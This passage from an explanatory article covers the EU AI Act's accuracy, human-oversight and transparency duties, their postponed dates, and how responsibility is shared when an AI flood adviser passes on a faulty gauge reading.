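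### What the Act requires, and when

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be accurate enough for their purpose and resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy.

Overall accuracy can hide missed events, as with Toronto's beach tool, so a useful statement about a flood model would give the share of floods it missed, its false alarms, and how both changed when gauges failed.

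Article 14 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that a system enable the people supervising it to understand its limitations, detect unexpected behaviour and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Awareness alone may not achieve much, because a supervisor who knows about the problem still can't correct the system if her screen shows only its conclusion. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of overreliance.

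These duties were due to apply to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The new dates don't depend on when the remaining standards appear, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

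According to McCann FitzGerald, a high-risk system already in use before December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private motorway company that installed a bridge detector in November 2027 might never have to comply. It isn't clear whether refitting the detector to new data every year would count as a significant change.

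Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI advisers, including those that aren't high-risk, have had to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, as Legal 500 reports. A resident in Valencia who asks a chatbot about the river should therefore know that no forecaster wrote the reply, but the reply may still omit the time of the sensor reading.

### Who is responsible when the adviser is wrong

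An AI adviser can't hold public office or answer to a court, so responsibility stays with people and organisations. Several of them may share it, for example, if a gauge jams, a water company's software passes on the reading without its timestamp, a language model's report to an emergency officer describes the river as steady, and the officer doesn't warn the town.

The water company is responsible for its gauge and software, the developer for its claims about what the model could do, and the officer for the decision not to warn. Whether any of them is legally liable depends on national law and on what each could reasonably have known. The officer's decision would be harder to defend if the police had already reported flooding, and easier if the agency had given her no other information and two minutes to decide.

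It is fair for an agency to keep a person in charge only if that person has the time, evidence and authority to reject the AI's advice. Without these, the person's main role is to take the blame if the advice is wrong.

Investigators will also need to know which readings the model received. Agencies correct their readings after a flood, as they did in Porto Alegre, so the official database may no longer contain the incorrect reading the model used. The operator should store each reading exactly as the model received it, with its time and flags, alongside the model's reply and the name of the person who acted on it.
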